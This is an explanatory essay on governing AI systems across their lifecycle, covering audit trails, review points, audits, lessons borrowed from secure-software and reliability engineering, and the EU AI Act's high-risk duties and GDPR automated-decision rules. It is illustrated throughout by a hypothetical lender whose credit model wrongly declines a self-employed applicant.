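# Audit trails, operational procedures and human review in the governance of AI systems

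## What lifecycle governance consists of

The AI lifecycle consists of requirements, data, training or adaptation, evaluation, release, operation, change and retirement. Lifecycle governance means attaching rules, responsibilities and checks to each of these stages, instead of relying on a single approval before or after release. Organisations do this by writing operational procedures, putting named people in charge of decisions at review points, keeping an audit trail and carrying out audits.

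The idea has moved from research into official guidance within a few years. In *SoK*, a survey of machine-learning governance, Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues (2021) followed models from data collection to retirement, a stage they noted others often omit. The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2023) have since issued a standard on the life cycle processes of AI systems, and the Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) sets requirements for government agencies at each stage from design to decommissioning. The number and names of the stages vary. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) starts earlier than most, when a system is commissioned, and ends later, when its decisions are investigated. The stages also do not run strictly in order, since a fault in operation can send a team back to the requirements, the data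 or the model.

### An invented lender

In a hypothetical example with assumed figures, a lender uses a model to recommend whether to approve or decline loan applications. The model handles 1,000 applications a day, and 50 of its recommendations are wrong, meaning that a person with the correct facts who applied the lender's credit policy would have recommended the opposite. Nobody at the lender knows in advance which 50 are wrong.

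The lender has four reviewers to check 1,000 recommendations a day by hand. Each has six hours a day for the work and needs ten minutes for a careful review, so each completes 36 and together they complete 144. The other 856 recommendations take effect without careful review. The lender would need 28 reviewers to cover all 1,000.

### Where harm enters the lifecycle

At the requirements stage, someone decides what the model should predict. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) shows how much this choice matters with a story about two engineers. One builds a smile detector that misses more smiles on women's faces, and it improves when she collects more pictures of women. Her colleague builds a model to predict which job candidates are suitable, using people's ratings of earlier candidates. His model also performs worse for women,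 but collecting more examples of women doesn't help, because the ratings are a poor measure of qualification and the new ones are distorted in the same way. The lender would repeat his mistake if it trained its model to predict which applications its loan officers used to approve, when it wants to know who repays.

The smile detector's fault arose at the data stage, where harm comes from decisions about whom the data cover. Suresh and Guttag give the example of data from smartphone apps, which under-represent older and poorer people because fewer of them own smartphones. Similarly, a lender's data on past loans might include very few self-employed borrowers.

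During training, a team may decide to use one model for everyone. This causes errors when the same fact means different things in different groups. A month of low income, for example, is a warning sign for a salaried employee but ordinary for a self-employed builder. A team that adapts another company's model must choose which base model to use. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, treat this choice as a governance commitment, because the team inherits the base model's limitations and depends on a supplier who may change it.

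Evaluation involves deciding what to measure, and an average can hide poor results for some groups. Suppose that 900 of the lender's 1,000 daily applicants are employees and 100 are self-employed, and that the model is right for 97 per cent of the employees and 77 per cent of the self-employed. It makes 27 errors among the employees and 23 among the self-employed, so it is right for 95 per cent of applicants overall. A test report with only the overall figure would not show that nearly a quarter of self-employed applicants receive a wrong recommendation. The Digital Transformation Agency gives the example of a cancer-detecting device whose 90 per cent average accuracy could hide poor results for a minority, and advises agencies to break their figures down by group.

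Before release, someone must also turn the model's output into a usable answer. The lender's model estimates the probability that an applicant will repay, and a manager picks the cut-off below which the system recommends declining the loan. With a higher cut-off, the lender rejects more people who would have repaid but lends to fewer who would not. If the manager changes the cut-off after the evaluation, the system goes live with error rates that nobody has tested.

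Once a system is in operation, the danger is that people will use it for a purpose nobody evaluated. Suresh and Guttag cite tools that predict whether a person will commit a crime, which courts have also used to help decide the length of sentences. The lender would have the same problem if staff began to set interest rates using a score that the team had tested only for approving and declining applications.

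Changes to an AI system are easy to underestimate because many of them leave the model itself unchanged. An engineer may change how the system reads an income field, judge the change too small to matter, and skip the tests.

Finally, an owner who retires a system may delete its records too, although a borrower can complain about a decision long after the model behind it has gone. The Australian standard requires agencies to preserve compliance records for later audits and inquiries. Retiring an AI agent carries a further risk because agents act with little supervision and often have access to other systems. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* lists lingering access and unintended agent activity among the results of a careless shutdown.

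### Procedures, review points, audit trails and audits

An operational procedure is a written or automated rule for what must happen when people release, change or monitor a system, or when it fails. The lender might require that no change to the model, or to the data it receives, goes live until a test shows that at least 95 per cent of recommendations are correct and the head of credit risk has approved the change. Software can enforce part of such a rule. Ojewale and colleagues describe a logging scheme that an organisation could configure to require a recorded approval before any recorded deployment.

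A review point is a place in the lifecycle or in daily operation where a named person must examine something and can stop or change it. Emailing a manager about each new version is not a review point if the manager cannot hold a version back. *Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) includes review points in its lifecycle model, with a justified go or no-go decision at each critical phase, assigned roles, and documents that the people in those roles must produce.

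An audit trail is a time-ordered record of technical events and human decisions, which an organisation keeps so that a later reader can detect any alteration. It differs from the documentation that many AI developers already publish, such as model cards, which describe a model at one moment, usually its release. Developers' own tools keep a running record of training runs and code versions, but Ojewale and colleagues observe that these tools often omit who approved a change and why. An audit trail records the approval alongside the technical event.

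An audit is a structured examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, using evidence such as the audit trail. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use "audit" only for examinations of what a system produces, mostly after deployment, and prefer "assurance" for those that also cover how people designed, built and deployed it. Other researchers call both audits, and lifecycle governance needs this broader meaning. Benbouzid and colleagues argue that the auditor and the audited organisation must know beforehand which standards apply, what evidence the auditor will collect, which tests the auditor will run and whose roles the auditor will ask about.

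None of these practices works well in isolation. The logging guidance in the Australian standard suggests that agencies record who modified a system, under what authority and why. The recorded authority is meaningful only if a procedure has assigned it to someone, and the recorded reason is only as good as the reviewer's thinking. An auditor depends on all of this. Without a trail, the auditor has to piece events together from staff memories and surviving emails. Without procedures, the trail still shows what people did, but the auditor has little to compare it with. An organisation that never audits itself can keep following a bad rule for years.

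### One declined application, traced back

Suppose a self-employed carpenter applies for a loan. The model recommends declining her, and the lender does so, although under its own credit policy it should have approved her. Six weeks later she complains, and an investigator takes up the case.

The investigator first uses the audit trail to find out which version of the model handled the application, what income the system recorded for the carpenter, what her score and the cut-off were, and whether a reviewer looked at the application. Ojewale and colleagues describe a similar invented case, in which a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards a mortgage that the underwriters later judge unsuitable. The bank's investigators need to know which version was live, what settings it had and who approved it, and in many organisations that information is scattered across engineering tools, configuration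 files and email threads. The carpenter's lender has kept a proper trail, which shows that her application was one of 856 that day that no reviewer opened, and that the system recorded her income as less than half the figure on her tax return.

The trail also shows that three weeks before she applied, an engineer changed the rule for reading income so that the system used the latest month instead of a twelve-month average, and she had earned less than usual that month. This looks like the explanation, but Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that a trail establishes the order of events and cannot by itself establish that one caused another. The investigator can test this by running her application again under the old rule with everything else the same. If the system then recommends approval, the change made the difference. The test is possible only if the lender kept the old version, which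 is one practical reason for the version control that the Digital Transformation Agency requires of agencies.

To decide whether the change should have gone live, the investigator starts with the procedure, which requires a test result of at least 95 per cent and approval from the head of credit risk. The trail shows that the engineer ran the test, the result was 95 per cent, and the head of credit risk approved the change the same afternoon. Because the lender had made this a review point, the investigator knows whom to ask what she looked at and whether she could have refused. She looked at the overall figure, and she could have refused.

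Everyone followed the procedure and the record is complete, but the carpenter still did not get her loan. An audit is needed to find out whether she is the only one and whether the rule itself is any good. The result depends on the audit's criteria. An auditor who checks the lender only against its own procedures will report full compliance, while one who also compares error rates across groups of applicants in the test results will find the 23 wrong recommendations per 100 self-employed applicants. The auditor can then examine the data stage, to find out how many self-employed borrowers the training data contained, and the requirements stage, where somebody chose a single average as the measure of success. Her case fits Cobbe and colleagues' observation that problems with a decision often originate outside the model, in the purposes people set for it and the assumptions they make around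 it.

### Reviewing a model and reviewing its outputs

"Review" can refer to two activities that are easy to confuse. Before a model is released, reviewers study its results over many test cases and decide whether it should go into use. Once it is in use, reviewers look at individual outputs, such as a recommendation about one applicant, and decide whether to let them stand. Cobbe and colleagues draw a related distinction between design time and run time, and ask for records that allow review of both individual decisions and the whole process.

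Model reviews are rare, but each one affects every application that follows. When the head of credit risk accepts 95 per cent, she accepts about 50 wrong recommendations a day, and however careful she is, she cannot tell that the carpenter's is one of them. She also has to assume that future applicants will resemble those in the test, though Suresh and Guttag point out that nothing guarantees this.

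A reviewer of outputs could have helped the carpenter, since ten minutes with her tax return would probably have exposed the wrong income figure. But such a reviewer can hardly see the pattern. If the four reviewers pick their 144 applications a day at random, about 14 will come from self-employed people, and about three of those will have a wrong recommendation. Each reviewer will see, on average, less than one of these errors a day among 36 files, and will treat it as an isolated case unless the reviewers record their corrections and somebody adds them up.

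A complaint about an individual decision can lead to a review of the whole system. Cobbe and colleagues mention that regulators investigated Apple Card after customers complained that its algorithm gave men higher credit limits than women. Each complaint began with particular credit limits, but the allegation concerned the whole system, so nobody could have settled it by reviewing a single customer's file.

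## Why governance is modelled on security and reliability engineering

Software companies know faults like the one that lost the carpenter her loan, in which a small change goes live unnoticed and harms a customer weeks later. Security engineers, who protect software from attackers, and reliability engineers, who keep online services running, learned to check a product throughout its life. The case for governing AI the same way has three steps.

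Harm can enter at any stage, from the choice of what to predict to the deletion of records, so a check at the end finds symptoms but tends to miss their causes. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) makes this point about penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a nearly finished product. According to the paper, if the testers find many flaws, the earlier work was inadequate, and the team should go back to it as well as fix the flaws. Even if the lender corrected every wrong recommendation its reviewers found, its training data would still contain very few self-employed borrowers.

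An AI system's performance can also change after release even if nobody modifies it. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, describes how a system that met its requirements at release can stop meeting them because real-world conditions no longer match the training data, a process known as drift. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, add that processor load, memory use and other standard computer measurements can stay normal while predictions get worse. A lender that trained its model in good economic years might not discover the problem until borrowers began to default in a recession.

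Finally, investigators cannot recover evidence that was never recorded. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) argues that developers are not held accountable for later claims about their systems because there are no traceable logs of the work from problem definition to operation. Chandrasekaran and colleagues want developers to gather evidence during training, because many claims about a model rest only on inspecting it afterwards. In the carpenter's case, the investigator could rerun her application only because the lender had kept the old rule for reading income.

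These steps make a good case for keeping records throughout, but they do not show that early checks prevent more harm than late ones, or that the benefit is worth the cost. Advocates rely on the experience of software companies for those two claims.

### What AI governance borrows

In early 2002, Microsoft began running "security pushes", in which product teams packed threat modelling, code review and security testing into a short period late in development. It then spread this work over every phase through the Security Development Lifecycle, launched in July 2004 according to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*. A security adviser joins each product team while it is settling the requirements and stays until release. During design, the team models threats and documents where an attacker could reach the software. Programmers follow coding standards, scan their code with automated tools and test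 the program with deliberately malformed input (fuzzing). While users try out a test version, the team reviews the code again, including code from earlier versions. Two to six months before completion, a central security team independent of the developers carries out a Final Security Review. After release, engineers investigate reported vulnerabilities and look for changes to the tools or process that would prevent similar mistakes. Microsoft still uses the process after 20 years and has kept revising it as AI and other technologies arrived.

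Lipner and Howard report that Microsoft's security staff ranked threat modelling as the most valuable of these activities, though the staff were giving an opinion, not a measurement. To build a threat model, a team lists what is worth protecting, the routes by which someone could reach it, what could go wrong on each route and how likely that is. It then chooses countermeasures. The lender might list the income figure as worth protecting, since every recommendation depends on it. An applicant could forge a payslip, and an engineer could change the way the system reads the figure. Comparing the recorded income with the applicant's latest tax return would help with both threats. The system could hold the application for a reviewer if the two figures differed by more than a third. The carpenter's application would have been held for review, because the system had recorded less than half the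 income on her return.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers guidance of this kind to the whole software industry in its Secure Software Development Framework. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) describes the framework as a set of high-level practices that NIST drew from existing standards in response to a 2021 executive order. A White House memorandum on the order requires organisations to attest that they use secure development practices.

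AI governance takes three practices from reliability engineering that Google's engineers did much to spread. The first is to set a service target, which states how well a service must perform and therefore how much failure is tolerable. The lender might promise that 999 of its 1,000 daily applicants will get an answer within a minute, which allows one late answer a day. Reliability engineers call this allowance an error budget. The second is the launch review, in which experienced engineers from outside the product team ask how a new service will cope with heavy traffic or a failed supplier, and how to switch it off. The third is the blameless incident review, which staff hold after a failure. They assume that their colleagues acted sensibly on what they knew, because people who fear punishment hide details. At the lender, such a review would spend much more time on why the test failed to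 catch the change to the income rule than on which engineer made it.

### The proposals of 2020 and 2021

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that AI developers should study past performance through detailed audit trails, as civil aviation does with flight data recorders. Later that year, he made recommendations at three levels in *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI*. Software teams would keep audit trails, test for bias and build interfaces that explain a system's outputs. Their organisations would hire and train people with safety in mind, report failures and near misses, and set up internal review boards. Outside bodies, such as accounting firms and insurers, would provide independent oversight.

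*Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a proposal for regulation. Its 20 authors included NASA engineers and a former chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board. The paper proposed that independent auditors check whether developers had assessed the risks before putting a system into use, whether the system kept an audit trail, and whether it followed the rules of its industry and location. The model was financial accounting. When the United States introduced common accounting principles in 1973, the securities regulator made listed companies adopt them in less than 18 months, and people now generally trust audited accounts, fraud aside.

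Both proposals were ahead of existing practice. Falco and colleagues wanted something like a building code for highly automated systems, but acknowledged that nobody had yet written the specifications. They also pointed out that a flight recorder alone does not explain a crash. Investigators interpret the recording together with witness interviews and physical evidence. Social robotics and the kind of AI they had in mind lacked both a standard recorder and a standard way to investigate accidents. Aviation's safety record is therefore weak evidence of what an audit trail would achieve on its own.

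### What researchers have built since

Nirujan and colleagues' systematic review gives the best overview of what followed. They searched six databases for work on responsible AI in machine-learning operations, the engineering practice of deploying models and keeping them running. They found 2,590 records, which they narrowed to 455 papers to read by removing duplicates and screening titles and abstracts. They kept 29 of these and added 11 by following citations and four from recent conferences, for a total of 44. Each paper had to offer a usable mechanism, tool or process, which excluded papers that only discussed principles.

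The two reviewers who screened the papers often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.43 for titles and abstracts and 0.28 for full papers. They settled conflicts by discussion. Another pair might well have chosen a different 44 papers, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any exact count.

Most studies concern monitoring AI systems in use, auditing and compliance, building checks into the development process, or tracing the origins of data and models. Fewer cover checks on data before training. Some results are practical. Coombs and colleagues, for example, built a registry that compares the output of medical-imaging AI at several healthcare facilities with diagnoses extracted from radiology reports, so that clinical administrators can investigate disagreements. Other teams write governance rules as software that can block a release,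 an approach known as policy as code.

The review's map of studies by lifecycle stage has 34 entries for deployment and 30 for monitoring, but only 11 for data collection and one for data labelling. It has no column for retirement. This imbalance is surprising in a field founded on the argument that late checks miss early causes. It arises partly because the review searched for work on systems in production, but researchers have still built much less for the stages where the smile detector and the hiring model went wrong.

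Human oversight also gets little coverage. Many of the papers say that people should review a system's decisions, but Nirujan and colleagues found few that explain how to assign responsibility, fit human decisions into daily operation or evaluate how well people and AI work together. Their list of open questions includes when a person should step in, which cases should come first, who should review them and how to resolve disagreements. The lender would need answers to all of these before deciding how to use its 144 daily reviews.

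Most of the studies offer designs, prototypes, experiments or case studies, and few follow a mechanism over a long period in production. Practice also lags behind the designs. Foalem and colleagues, cited by Nirujan and colleagues, examined 85 open-source projects that used software libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation. Even in these projects, developers mostly logged ordinary technical information and rarely kept fairness measures or results for subgroups. Alenezi surveyed the wider literature on engineering AI systems and concluded that the direction of change is well established but that researchers have not adequately measured the size of the benefit.

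### Evidence from secure development

If direct evidence for AI is thin, the record of secure software development matters more. Microsoft's published figures are encouraging. Michael Howard said in an interview with Microsoft's press office that Windows Server 2003, the first operating system built with large parts of the new process, had 63 per cent fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in its first year than Windows 2000. For home users' software, Computerworld reported 66 known bugs in Windows Vista's first year, against 129 in Windows XP's.

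The size of the improvement depends on how one counts. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* gives 62 security bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, a fall of 61 per cent. Microsoft elsewhere counted only critical and important bulletins in each product's first 320 days and found 40 and 9, respectively, a fall of 78 per cent. The company had no formal severity ratings when it released Windows 2000, so it rated the Windows 2000 bulletins afterwards.

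A larger difficulty is that nobody built a version of Windows Server 2003 without the process for comparison. The two products came out years apart, and better tools or more experienced programmers could explain part of the fall. Lipner and Howard called it "premature" to make conclusive claims and described their samples as small. Microsoft's *Q&A* (2010), an interview with Lipner, ran under a headline advising against judging the company's security by its number of bulletins. He said the main gain was fewer vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit. He later pointed to fuzz tests by an outside researcher, Dan Kaminsky, which also showed a significant reduction. These tests are better evidence because a tester can treat old and new versions alike and does not have to wait for other people to report flaws.

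Zahan and colleagues looked for the same effect across many projects and found the opposite. For 2,422 packages from npm and PyPI, two public collections of reusable code, they compared the number of reported vulnerabilities with the score from an automated tool that rates security practices from 0 to 10. Each extra point was associated with about half a vulnerability more. The score explained only 4 per cent of the variation in vulnerabilities, and models that used the individual practices explained at most 12 per cent.

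Zahan and colleagues note that well-run packages may have more reported vulnerabilities because they are popular, and more people search popular code for flaws. The sample also includes only packages with at least one reported vulnerability, so it would leave out any package that good practices had kept free of them. For these reasons, the study does not show that secure development makes software worse.

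The number of faults discovered depends partly on how hard people look for them. If the lender's four reviewers check 144 applications a day at random and spot every error in them, they will record about seven errors a day. If the lender hires four more reviewers, the figure will rise to about 14, although the model is no worse than before. Judging the model by recorded errors would therefore discourage a manager from hiring more reviewers.

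### Is it cheaper to fix faults early?

Advocates of early checks often also argue that a fault costs more to fix the longer it stays in a system. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced nearly every citation of this rule to one 1981 textbook and related works. In the textbook's data, which came from large systems of the 1970s, costs rose as much as a hundredfold before delivery.

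Menzies and colleagues then tested the rule on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, in which developers had logged in minutes how long they worked on defects, and found nothing like a hundredfold rise. For a defect that arose during coding, the median repair took 10 minutes at code review and 13 at system testing. Requirements defects took 13 minutes at the first review and 24 at system testing, but the times varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. The only significant increase was for defects from the planning stage, which took 8 minutes to fix at requirements review and 24 at unit testing.

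The result is strong evidence against a universal law, but it comes from a particular kind of project. Half of the projects lasted 61 days or less, and half had teams of six people or fewer. All used the Team Software Process, a method promoted by the employer of two of the study's authors. Under this method, developers review their own work and one another's at each phase, and they had removed 44 per cent of defects before coding began. The study therefore compares early and late repairs within projects that checked their work throughout. It does not show what happens when a team leaves all its checking to the end. The data also stop at delivery, and AI governance has most at stake after that point.

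The study also measures developers' time and leaves out harm to users. The lender's engineer might need an hour to restore the old income rule whether someone spots the problem before release or after the carpenter complains. But by the time the carpenter complains, the new rule has been live for nine weeks. If the lender works seven days a week, it has used the rule on 63,000 applications, and restoring the old one does nothing for the people it has already turned down. Preventing that harm is a better reason for early checks than saving repair time, and the findings of Menzies and colleagues don't weaken it.

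### Where AI differs from ordinary software

Even if secure development works, AI may differ from ordinary software in ways that weaken the comparison. Security engineers can usually recognize a fault, because no program is meant to let attackers run their own code. Many AI systems have no comparable specification of what every output should be, and people use machine learning partly because they cannot write the rules down.

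Alenezi proposes writing the specification as a test. The team chooses evaluation cases, measures such as accuracy or the gap between groups, and a threshold for each measure. A system is acceptable if it meets every threshold. The specification covers the code, data, model, prompts and computing environment together, because a change to any of these can alter the system's behaviour. The team can then check whether the system is correct, but only for the cases and measures it included. The lender's rule of 95 per cent overall was a specification of this kind, and it did not catch the carpenter's problem.

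A related objection is that people disagree about what the thresholds should be. Suppose the lender could switch to a model that is right for 96 per cent of employees and 86 per cent of the self-employed. It would make 36 errors a day among the 900 employees and 14 among the 100 self-employed applicants. The total would still be 50, but with nine more errors among employees and nine fewer among the self-employed. Whether that is an improvement depends on what one thinks the lender owes each group, which no test can settle. Chandrasekaran and colleagues treat such conflicts as normal. Because each party defines risk according to its own goals, they model governance as a game between developers, users and regulators. They also assume that society has already agreed on norms for weighing risks against benefits, but on questions like this one it often hasn't. Lifecycle governance can ensure that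 a named person chooses the threshold and records the reasons, which gives critics something definite to contest, but it cannot make the choice legitimate.

AI systems also fail statistically. A programmer can often trace a security flaw to particular lines of code and remove it, but a model that is wrong about one applicant in 20 has no faulty line to delete, and a change that corrects some errors may introduce others. This objection is weaker against reliability engineering, where a service target already allows a certain rate of failure. Even in security, a test can be useful without finding every bug, as Lipner and Howard say of fuzzing.

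Release checks can take the uncertainty into account. Alenezi calls a check statistically sound at level δ if it meets this condition:

Pr(the check accepts the system | the system is unacceptable) ≤ δ

The lender's own rule does badly by this standard. Suppose it tests each model on 1,000 randomly chosen past applications and releases any model that gets at least 950 right. A model whose true accuracy is just under 95 per cent would pass slightly more than half the time, through luck in the choice of cases. To keep that chance below 5 per cent, the lender would have to require at least 962 correct answers, but this stricter rule would also reject some models that are good enough.

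However, better statistics cannot supply missing outcomes. An engineer knows within seconds whether a web page has loaded, but the lender waits months or years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the people it declined would have done so. Nirujan and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine, where a correct warning can lead doctors to prevent the event that would have confirmed it. Automated judges can only partly substitute for these outcomes. The review cites Bena and colleagues, who found that language models can change their verdict on a system when someone reorders the prompts or examples.

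The remaining worry is that people will follow the process without achieving its purpose. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), an early framework for internal audits, advises against yes-or-no questions because they encourage box-ticking, and suggests asking engineers to describe how they assess risk. Automated checks have the same weakness. The tool in Zahan and colleagues' study checks for a security policy by looking for a file with a particular name, which a developer could create in a minute. AI governance is exposed to this problem because, as Nirujan and colleagues observe, the research is most mature where people can turn a principle into a document or a technical control.

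Lipner and Howard tried to keep teams from treating the process as a formality. They said that threat modelling would achieve nothing if nobody acted on the models, and that the Final Security Review was more than a pass-or-fail exercise. If reviewers found a pattern of vulnerabilities, the team had to look for the cause in its earlier work, such as its training or tools.

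## Working out which controls a system needs

People are most likely to follow a process for its own sake when they do not know what harm each control should prevent. An organisation can guard against this by following set steps to choose its controls. It first lists the AI systems it uses and describes what each is for and whom it affects. It then ranks their risks, finds the rules that apply and gives every control an owner.

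### From a list of systems to a list of owners

The list needs an entry for each use, because one model can have several. Suppose the lender finds five uses. Its model recommends whether to approve loans. Some staff have also begun to set interest rates with the model's score, which a list of software would have missed. A filter freezes accounts when it detects signs of fraud, a chatbot answers customers' questions, and a tool from an outside supplier sorts job applications.

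For each use, the lender writes down the purpose, the data, the supplier, the people affected and what happens after the system produces an output. The loan model affects joint applicants and guarantors as well as the person who fills in the form. The lender should also record that 856 of the 1,000 daily recommendations take effect without careful review, since a wrong output does more harm when nobody checks it before it affects the customer.

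Many organisations rank risks by multiplying a severity score by a measure of frequency, which can give odd results. If the chatbot gives 500 customers a day the wrong opening hours, and each error has a severity of 1 out of 5, it scores 500. If the loan model's 50 errors each have a severity of 4, it scores only 200. This calculation treats one wrongly declined loan as being as bad as four wasted trips to a branch, which is not what a severity of 4 means. The lender would do better to rank its systems by the worst harm they could plausibly cause, and use the number of people affected to order systems at the same level. It should move a system up if the harm is hard to reverse or slow to come to light.

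The legal category of a system can differ from this ranking. The EU AI Act sorts systems into four levels of risk, mostly by use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan among the high-risk uses. The Act exempts financial fraud detection from the credit-scoring category, so the lender's fraud filter may not be subject to the high-risk duties. The lender should still give the filter strong controls, because it could lock a customer out of her account on the day her rent is due.

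Other rules vary by place and industry. For example, New York City requires bias audits of some hiring tools, and makers of medical devices can agree on changes with the US regulator in advance.

Finally, each control needs an owner with the authority to stop or change something, and the time and information to know when to do so. The engineer who changes the income rule should not also approve the change. A committee can advise, but if its members own a control jointly, each can assume that another is looking after it.

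### What the EU AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. The lender trained the model it uses, so it has both roles if it operates in the EU. A lender that buys a model is normally only a deployer. The value-chain rules, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, make it the provider if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it.

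The EU postponed most of these duties in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. For uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring and hiring, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risk throughout the system's lifecycle. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate them, and take measures against them. It must also consider foreseeable misuse, which for the lender would include using the score to set interest rates. The provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds it defined beforehand, but the Act does not set the thresholds, so the lender could keep its rule of 95 per cent overall.

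Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where logs must include the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match. A lender, for example, has to work out for itself which events its system should log.

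An ICML paper, *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026), argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors do not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI work together. These logs miss many serious failures, which come from confusion about who should do what or from oversight that nobody exercised. No court has settled whether Article 12 requires more than these logs. Recording human oversight is useful either way, since the investigator in the carpenter's case needed to know that no reviewer had opened her file.

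Articles 19 and 26 of the Act require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Financial institutions keep them with the records that financial services law already requires. Six months would have been enough for the carpenter, who complained after six weeks, but a pattern of bad lending may take years to appear. Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years, so after six months an investigator might still be able to read how the model was supposed to work but not what it did with a particular application. The lender should keep the logs for longer where data protection law allows it.

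Article 14 requires the provider to design, build and supply the system so that its human overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. These requirements do not set how many outputs people must review or how many errors they must catch, so it is unclear whether the lender's 144 reviews a day are enough. Whether reviewers can resist automation bias is a question for experiments.

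Article 17 combines these duties in a quality management system, a documented set of policies, procedures and instructions. The system has 13 required elements, including tests before, during and after development, procedures for managing changes, record-keeping, and an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and staff. Banks can meet most of the article by following their existing rules on internal governance, but they must still add the Act's arrangements for risk management, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents.

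While the system is in use, deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, make sure that input data under their control are relevant and sufficiently representative, and tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. Before first using a credit-scoring system, a deployer must also assess its impact on fundamental rights. The assessment covers how and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it could harm, how people will oversee it and how those affected can complain. Much of this material would come from the second step of the lender's own exercise, which describes each use and the people affected.

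Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. In practice, the lender does not have this duty before December 2027. The article is outside the postponed chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until the new dates. Financial institutions can build the plan into their existing monitoring systems if these give equivalent protection, according to the guide *Article 72* on the data protection site rgpd.com.

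The amendment made few changes to the wording of these duties, and none to Articles 9, 12, 14, 19 and 26. In Article 17, it emphasised that the quality system should suit the provider's size. In Article 72, it replaced a compulsory template for the monitoring plan with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

### Does the delay help?

According to the amending regulation, the delay was needed mainly because the technical standards, the national authorities and the assessment bodies were late. Without the delay, companies would have had to interpret the Act by themselves and perhaps redo the work once the standards arrived.

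A draft European standard on quality management, prEN 18286, turns Article 17 of the EU AI Act into controls that organisations can implement and auditors can check, according to the law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*. The engineering association VDE notes that the draft makes top management responsible for the compliance strategy and requires defined roles throughout the organisation. Once the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. The draft doesn't give this presumption of conformity, but it can guide a company's preparations. The European standards bodies have also been working with ISO/IEC 24970, an international project on AI system logging.

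When the Commission proposed the change in November 2025, it wanted to tie the start of the duties to the standards being ready. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, as the law firm Cuatrecasas recounts in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Fixed dates make planning easier, but the duties will now begin even if the standards are late again. Companies could still comply without the standards, since Article 17 already requires providers to document what other means they will use in that case.

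Some critics think the EU changed too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU only gained time. Raposo, a lawyer, considers the high-risk duties themselves excessive, and a later date does not make them lighter. By contrast, the EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about postponing core protections while AI was developing so quickly. In a joint opinion in January 2026, they asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties.

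The treatment of older systems matters more than either side's general argument suggests. If a system is already in use when the high-risk duties take effect in December 2027, they will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The lender's current model could therefore remain exempt. The delay gives companies 16 more months to put credit-scoring and hiring systems into use on these terms. Lenders also have a reason to describe later changes as minor.

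The delay helps companies that would otherwise have built their controls twice. It helps applicants only if companies use the time to build better controls, and there is no evidence yet on whether they do.

### Decisions made without a person

Data protection law already applies to the lender. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based solely on automated processing. A company may still make such decisions if it needs them for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

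An organisation cannot avoid the rule by giving a person a nominal role in the decision. The EU's data protection authorities say in their guidance that oversight should come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, and should not be a token gesture. In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The lender's 856 unreviewed recommendations plainly raise this issue, and the other 144 would too if the reviewers approved whatever the model recommended.

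The UK relaxed its version with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which generally permits significant automated decisions if the organisation tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The Act treats a decision as solely automated when there is no meaningful human involvement, so British lenders also need evidence of what their reviewers do.

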